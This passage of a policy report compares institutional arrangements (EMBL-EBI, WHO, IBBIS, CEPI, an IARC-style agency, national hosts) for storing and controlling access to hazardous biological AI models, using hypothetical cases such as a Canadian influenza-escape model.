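WHO's Director-General has much the same duty as CERN's to waive an employee's immunity. The 1947 convention also requires agencies to provide some way of settling private claims, but in practice this can do very little for claimants. In 2010 United Nations peacekeepers from Nepal brought cholera to Haiti, where the disease killed about 10,000 people. The United Nations declared the victims' claims "not receivable", and American courts dismissed a lawsuit because the organisation had immunity. The Secretary-General apologised in 2016 and promised money for Haiti, but governments contributed only a small part of it. The United Nations' rules are separate from WHO's but similar enough for the case to be a warning about both.

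WHO could avoid some of these problems by using a national laboratory's computers, as it uses national laboratories for smallpox. The laboratory's own government could then search the building and prosecute its staff, and victims could try to sue the laboratory. EMBL could do the same with a national supercomputing centre. In both cases, keeping the server under national law would increase accountability but give one government more power over the server.

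Hosting the models would also give WHO a conflict of interest, because governments look to it to help investigate the origin of unusual outbreaks. If an outbreak might have begun with a model stolen from WHO, its experts would be investigating their own employer, and governments that already distrusted WHO would have a good reason to reject the findings. If the model had come from EMBL-EBI, WHO could investigate as an outsider. WHO could not force the institute to let its investigators in, but a refusal by EMBL would be public, and EMBL's member states would have to explain it.

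## Ways to divide the tasks among institutions

In the imagined theft near Cambridge, EMBL kept the weights, ran the service, judged its own security and held most of the evidence. No rule requires one organization to do all of this. WHO writes the rules for the smallpox virus that two national laboratories store, and data access committees decide who may use the genetic files that EMBL-EBI keeps. A few organizations have recently begun to divide the work of guarding hazardous biological data and AI tools, or have published plans to do so.

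### Restricted files at IBBIS

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), which published Carter and Butchello's framework, launched the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) in February 2024. NTI (2024) described it as an independent organization to be headquartered in Geneva. IBBIS now controls access to files from a Microsoft-led study of companies that make DNA to order.

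These companies compare orders with known dangerous sequences, to avoid supplying material for making a toxin or a virus. In 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann found that freely available AI tools could redesign ricin, a plant toxin, so that the screening software missed it. A larger team repeated the test with 72 proteins and helped the companies improve their software before telling the public. The team worked entirely on computers, so nobody knows how many of the redesigned proteins would have been toxic.

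The team submitted its paper to *Science*, and the reviewers asked for sensitive details it had held back. In *When AI Meets Biology*, Horvitz (2025) describes the compromise the journal accepted, under which IBBIS releases the details only to approved researchers. He believes no leading journal had formally endorsed such an arrangement before. On a Microsoft Research podcast, Tessa Alexanian, IBBIS's technical lead, described three tiers of material. The lowest holds the redesigned sequences, the next adds a record of which ones the software caught, and the highest holds the code that produced the sequences.

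Applicants tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want to do. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise not to disclose the material. Alexanian said that the designers had concentrated on what should keep a person out, so most scientists with a recognizable employer and a reason should get in. When IBBIS refuses somebody, it gives its reasons and invites a reply, though the reply goes back to IBBIS itself. The NIH's committees offer much less to researchers they refuse.

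Alexanian called the scheme a pilot in October 2025. IBBIS does not appear to have published how many people have applied since then or how many it has refused, so it is too early to judge how well the committee works. IBBIS now also handles requests for the supplementary data of a 2026 follow-up study, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, which tested the software on short fragments of the redesigned sequences. Alexanian said that IBBIS was discussing similar arrangements with other people who hold hazardous data.

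A host for models should copy two features of the scheme. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to fund the work permanently, and the terms let another trusted organization take over if IBBIS closes. By contrast, EMBL has complained that many open biological databases depend on short-term grants. The terms also let IBBIS release material once the danger has passed.

IBBIS hands over copies of data, as the EGA does, and does not run models. It is also not fully independent, because Alexanian co-wrote the study whose data IBBIS guards, and Microsoft led the study and paid for the endowment. These limits matter little for a few files of moderate hazard. For a hazardous model, IBBIS could plausibly vet applicants for several developers while another organization kept the weights.

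### NTI's advice to hosting services

NTI's *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* (2024) recommended a shared service for managed access before IBBIS received its first files. Carter and Butchello develop the idea and use the word "platform" for both the computers that hold a tool and the organization that governs access to it. The work can be divided between institutions, although this definition makes it easy to assume that one body must do both. In one of their case studies, of an American national laboratory that develops tools for biodefence, the funders generally determine who should be vetted and the laboratory checks that those people are legitimate.

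They advise hosts to apply transparent criteria consistently, offer well-monitored API access, and help scientists find, compare and maintain tools. A host could also take over jobs that small laboratories do badly, such as writing licences, setting cybersecurity requirements and checking users. Some experts they interviewed thought a host should give out the full code, data and weights when peer review requires it. At the top risk level, that would defeat the purpose of hosting. Reviewers could instead test the model inside a trusted research environment that prevents them from downloading it.

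Carter and Butchello suggest different hosts for different levels of risk. A new, independent platform may be most useful for lower-risk tools, which have many users and many similar alternatives. Higher-risk tools may be better hosted by a community that already has a common funder or purpose, because its organizers know the users and their projects. This counts against EMBL-EBI as a host for higher-risk tools, since it serves millions of people and has no reason to know them. Community hosting also favours insiders, so scientists outside these communities would need another way to apply.

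Small organizations told Carter and Butchello that they struggled with the cost of cloud computing, lawyers and staff to check each user. American national laboratories had few such problems. At one of them, only laboratory staff run the restricted model, which simulates epidemics using detailed data on the US population. When a federal agency has a question, they run the model and brief the agency on the results. This is probably the safest form of hosting, but the computing power needed to run the full model limits its use, and few journals will publish results from a model that nobody else can examine.

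The same method could suit the most hazardous biological models. The virologist in Dakar would send her strains and receive a ranking without entering the system. At EMBL, however, if staff ran the model for her, the ranking would look more like the laboratory's own result, which would make the publication clause relevant again.

### CEPI's Pandemic Preparedness Engine

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), a foundation that funds vaccine development, is planning the sort of community platform that Carter and Butchello describe. Its Pandemic Preparedness Engine is meant to combine data and AI tools for every stage from tracking a new pathogen to getting a vaccine approved. Sarah Carter, who also co-wrote the NTI framework, and Olsen of CEPI set out the access plan in *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI’s Pandemic Preparedness Engine*. Users will face stricter checks for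 more dangerous tools and data, and those who need the full system will sign contracts with CEPI and its partners.

Unlike WHO, CEPI can make its security conditions binding without a treaty, because it can refuse to fund developers who do not accept them. It also plans to use the same system of access controls for patient data, commercial secrets and dangerous capabilities, so applicants would not need several separate reviews. But the committees would have to ask different questions about each, as the comparison between genetic data and hazardous models shows.

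It is still undecided who will govern the engine. Carter and Olsen want clear, objective criteria set in advance. Participants at a workshop that CEPI held with WHO's African office in Nairobi in March 2026 wanted judgements about trusted users to depend on context, with representative and transparent oversight. Both aims are reasonable, but they are in tension. For example, a rule requiring three publications is easy to defend but would exclude a competent scientist at a new institute. A flexible committee could admit her but would find it harder to show that it had treated everyone alike.

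CEPI's plan is weak evidence that managed access works, because technical development of the engine has only just begun. It is also not independent support for NTI's framework, because the two projects share an author and a backer, the philanthropy Sentinel Bio.

### A research agency inside WHO

WHO already contains a research body controlled by a smaller group of states, the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) in Lyon. The World Health Assembly created it by resolution in 1965, without a new treaty. About 30 states participate in and fund it. Their representatives sit on its Governing Council with WHO's Director-General, and a separate Scientific Council gives expert advice. A WHO member that wants to join must persuade the existing participants that it can contribute to the agency's scientific work.

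The Assembly could create a similar agency for hazardous models. Willing states could fund it and begin work without waiting for all of WHO's members to agree on the details. Any WHO member could apply to join, so the agency would have a better claim than EMBL to represent the people at risk, with a governing body of similar size. It would not settle the question of American participation, because only WHO members can take part. As part of WHO, the agency would also share WHO's immunity.

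IARC is most relevant to setting rules. It is best known for classifying substances and activities by the strength of the evidence that they cause cancer. Independent experts make the judgement, and national regulators then decide whether to ban or limit anything. An agency for hazardous models could likewise convene specialists to judge a model's capabilities and leave others to run it. IARC has no experience of keeping dangerous pathogens or models away from attackers, so it is a precedent only for this division of tasks.

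### Proposals for a "CERN for AI"

Others have proposed a new international laboratory modelled on CERN. Chatham House, a London policy institute, reviewed these proposals, which mostly concern large general-purpose AI systems and differ on what should be built.

- Gary Marcus, a computer scientist, wants an institution that brings leading researchers together for safety work beyond the means of any one company or country. Its principles would include scientific openness.
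- Ian Hogarth, who chaired the United Kingdom's AI Safety Institute, favours safer research in a controlled, centralized environment without a profit motive.
- Holger Hoos, a professor of AI, imagines a "beacon" that would attract talent from all over the world.
- Some supporters would have the laboratory build no AI systems of its own. It would study the safety of models that companies had agreed to share.

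Belfield (2024) proposes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that the United States, its allies and companies together train the most advanced models, at sites with extensive security controls. A separate international agency, modelled on the IAEA, would monitor compliance with safeguards and help to share the benefits. This would separate training from inspection, although the agency would still have a double mandate like the IAEA's.

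CERN's openness makes it a poor example for an institution that keeps hazardous models. Its treaty requires it to publish its results, and its success depends on thousands of visiting scientists sharing data. A laboratory run on Marcus's principles would face constant pressure to release what it held. Hogarth's controlled environment would avoid this by copying CERN's scale and public funding but not its open practices. Chatham House also reports a worry that testers at a central laboratory might need to copy companies' models, which could spread a model before anyone had tested it properly.

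The analogy is also weak because states built CERN when no European country could afford its machines alone, whereas many biological models cost little to train. Belfield's plan to deny advanced chips to countries without certified regulation works only if dangerous training needs huge, visible computing centres. A university could train a hazardous biological model with far fewer chips, and his agency might never notice.

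Protecting model weights may be a better reason to pool money. Belfield cites a RAND scale of five security levels for weights, of which only the upper levels protect against the most capable states. When he wrote, in September 2024, no company had reached level three. A university laboratory is unlikely to reach level five by itself, but several countries could reasonably share the cost of one site that did, without adopting CERN's publication rules.

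### One model under four arrangements

Suppose a laboratory at a Canadian university has trained a model that predicts which mutations would let an influenza virus escape existing antibodies. Outside experts place it at the top risk level. The laboratory has not published the weights and has no money to run a service, so it offers the model to a host on condition that only vetted scientists use it. Forty people apply for access in the first month. The host turns down a researcher at a new institute in Lagos, and soon afterwards an unusual influenza outbreak begins in Nigeria.

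If EMBL-EBI took on all the tasks, it could sign a deposit contract and receive the encrypted files much as it receives genetic data. It would have to add a trusted research environment and find the computing power. Canada is not a member of EMBL, so one member state could block the deposit if the Council treated it as formal co-operation.

Working alone would also weaken EMBL's legal position. As sole host, EMBL would have to test the model, and the publication clause would cover its test results. The researcher in Lagos would have to appeal to EMBL, which had refused her and where her government has no vote. EMBL would have no official channel for confirming the outbreak.

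WHO could confirm it within hours through Nigeria's health ministry, and Nigeria could help to set the rules in the Assembly. The problem would come earlier, when the Canadian laboratory asked where to send the weights, because WHO has no suitable secure computing service. It would probably rent a company's machines or turn to a national laboratory, as it did for smallpox. The tasks would then be split anyway, under an arrangement that WHO had improvised after accepting the model.

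A new treaty laboratory could have the most suitable rules, because its founders could limit the duty to publish, require inspection by an independent outside body and oblige member states to compensate victims. But a treaty would probably take years, and the Canadian laboratory needs a host now. By the time the new laboratory opened, the student who trained the model would have left, and somebody else might have published a similar one.

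In the fourth arrangement, EMBL-EBI or a national supercomputing centre keeps the weights and runs the system. A separate body classifies the model, writes the access rules and hears appeals. That body might eventually be an agency like IARC. Until then, WHO's advisory group could draft the rules and a committee like the one at IBBIS could hear the appeals. The operator's staff would make the first decision on each applicant. The separate body would bring in its own specialists to test the model inside the system, so the results would belong to that body and not to EMBL. The researcher in Lagos could appeal to people who do not work for the operator.

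Since only refused applicants would appeal, the separate body should also examine a sample of the approvals and be able to cancel them. It would need access to the operator's records, and the contract would have to guarantee that access before the weights arrived.

| Task | EMBL-EBI alone | WHO alone | New treaty laboratory | Split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the weights | Has long kept deposited files closed, but would need stronger security | Has no suitable site | Could build one for the purpose, after years of delay | Science organization, at one site |
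| Running the computers | Would have to add a locked system and find computing power | Would have to rent or borrow them | Would have to build or rent them | Science organization |
| Deciding who gets access | Its own committee, with no outside appeal | Expert committee, with help from health ministries | Its own committee, under treaty rules | Operator decides first, separate body hears appeals and checks approvals |
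| Setting the rules | Council of mostly European states, under a treaty poorly suited to security decisions | Broadest membership, but can mostly only recommend | Binding on the states that join | Separate body, binding on the operator by contract |
| Answering for failures | Immune from most claims | Immune, and might have to investigate its own leak | Treaty could require compensation | Each body could blame the other |

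This division of tasks does best on access and rules, and it uses existing skills. The comparison slightly overstates its advantages, because EMBL and WHO have long records to criticise, while nobody has yet run a hazardous model this way. Its most serious weakness is in the last row.

### The case against a split

If someone stole the Canadian model, the operator could blame the separate body's security rules, and the separate body could blame how the operator had applied them. One advantage of a single host is that outsiders know which institution is responsible.

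International agreements on nuclear accidents deal with this problem by making a plant's operator liable, whoever caused the accident, and requiring it to carry insurance. A contract for a hazardous model could do the same. The operator would compensate victims first, then recover money from the separate body that wrote the rules if those rules had been at fault. EMBL would have to promise to waive its immunity for such claims, and member states would have to guarantee the money. An operator might well refuse to pay for harm caused by rules it had not written, but the aim would still be to settle liability before a theft.

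Dividing the tasks can also confuse the public. In 2015 IARC classified the weedkiller glyphosate as probably able to cause cancer in people. The following year, a joint expert meeting of WHO and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization concluded that traces of it in food were unlikely to pose a cancer risk. Both could be right because the two groups had asked different questions, but many people saw a contradiction, and each side of the political debate quoted the finding it preferred. Similarly, if a rule-setting body called a model hazardous while the operator's scientists told journalists it was harmless, developers would quote the operator.

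Delay is the other common objection. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* suggests that Biosecurity Data Levels might have restricted early experiments on how mutations helped the virus enter cells and escape antibodies. Requiring two organizations to agree would make such delays longer. Setting up the split could also be slow, since EMBL's formal agreements with other international bodies need a unanimous vote.

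The operator could admit users provisionally once WHO had confirmed an outbreak, and the separate body could review them a few days later. But an attacker would then know when to apply. Vetting public-health laboratories in every region beforehand would be safer, and in an emergency the committee would then only have to approve the project.

Dividing the tasks also costs more and exposes secrets to more people. Carter and Butchello expect few tools to reach the higher risk levels, so a separate body might employ specialists, lawyers and an appeals panel for a handful of models. The body could spread this cost by serving several operators, including those that hold restricted data. Letting more people see the logs and test results would still be a risk, which is a good reason to keep the body small.

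### National and non-governmental hosts

A government could avoid most of these negotiations by hosting models itself. EBRC (2026), a memo from the Engineering Biology Research Consortium in the United States, proposes federal infrastructure for managed access to biological data. It argues that requiring grant-holders to write data management plans has left American data fragmented, while AI models can now combine information from many collections. A government could use much the same system of identity checks and secure computing for models.

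National hosts have strong practical advantages. The American laboratories that Carter and Butchello studied already had computers, lawyers and procedures for checking outsiders. Police can enter a national laboratory under ordinary law, and a legislature can require developers with public grants to deposit hazardous models there. Belfield expects companies to need help from intelligence agencies to reach the highest security levels. An international organization whose staff are barred from taking instructions from any government would find that help harder to accept, and other member states might suspect the intelligence agency of reading the logs without permission.

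The main disadvantage is for foreign scientists. Interviewees told Carter and Butchello that some international users and developers might find it difficult to join a platform run by the American government. One added that scientists might hesitate to identify themselves in case their research interests made them targets for funding cuts or intimidation. A government in a dispute with Senegal could also close the Dakar virologist's account for reasons unrelated to biosecurity, and she could not appeal to an international body.

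Several countries could each host the models that their own developers produced, so the weights would never have to cross a border. They would need common rules to stop applicants refused by one country from applying to another. A separate international body could write the rules and hear appeals from foreign users, while national institutions hosted the models. The countries would also have to give up some control over who entered their laboratories, and those with the most advanced models might be the least willing to do so.

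Non-governmental hosts can start fastest because they don't need states to vote. Biohub, a research organization funded by Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg and unrelated to WHO's BioHub, already reviews applications to use restricted keywords and sequences on its platform. According to Biohub's *Request for Research Access*, approval may take up to 30 days. That allows more time for checks than Google's three business days for AlphaFold 3, but it would be too slow in an outbreak. An ordinary non-profit or company also lacks the legal protection from lawsuits and police searches that EMBL and WHO have.

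Private charities depend on a few donors and have no authority over anyone who has not signed a contract with them. A private host can stop offering a model when its owners change their priorities, and a court judgment against it may be worth little after a pandemic, since no charity could pay the damages. Its founders also usually choose its reviewers. An endowment and a named successor, as at IBBIS, would reduce the danger of sudden closure but would not fix the other problems.

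For the Canadian laboratory, the quickest workable arrangement would probably be for a Canadian public computing centre to keep the weights and a non-governmental committee to vet applicants under published rules. This would need no treaty, and Canadian police could investigate a theft. The researcher in Lagos could challenge a refusal before the committee, but the committee could not help her if the Canadian government excluded foreign users.
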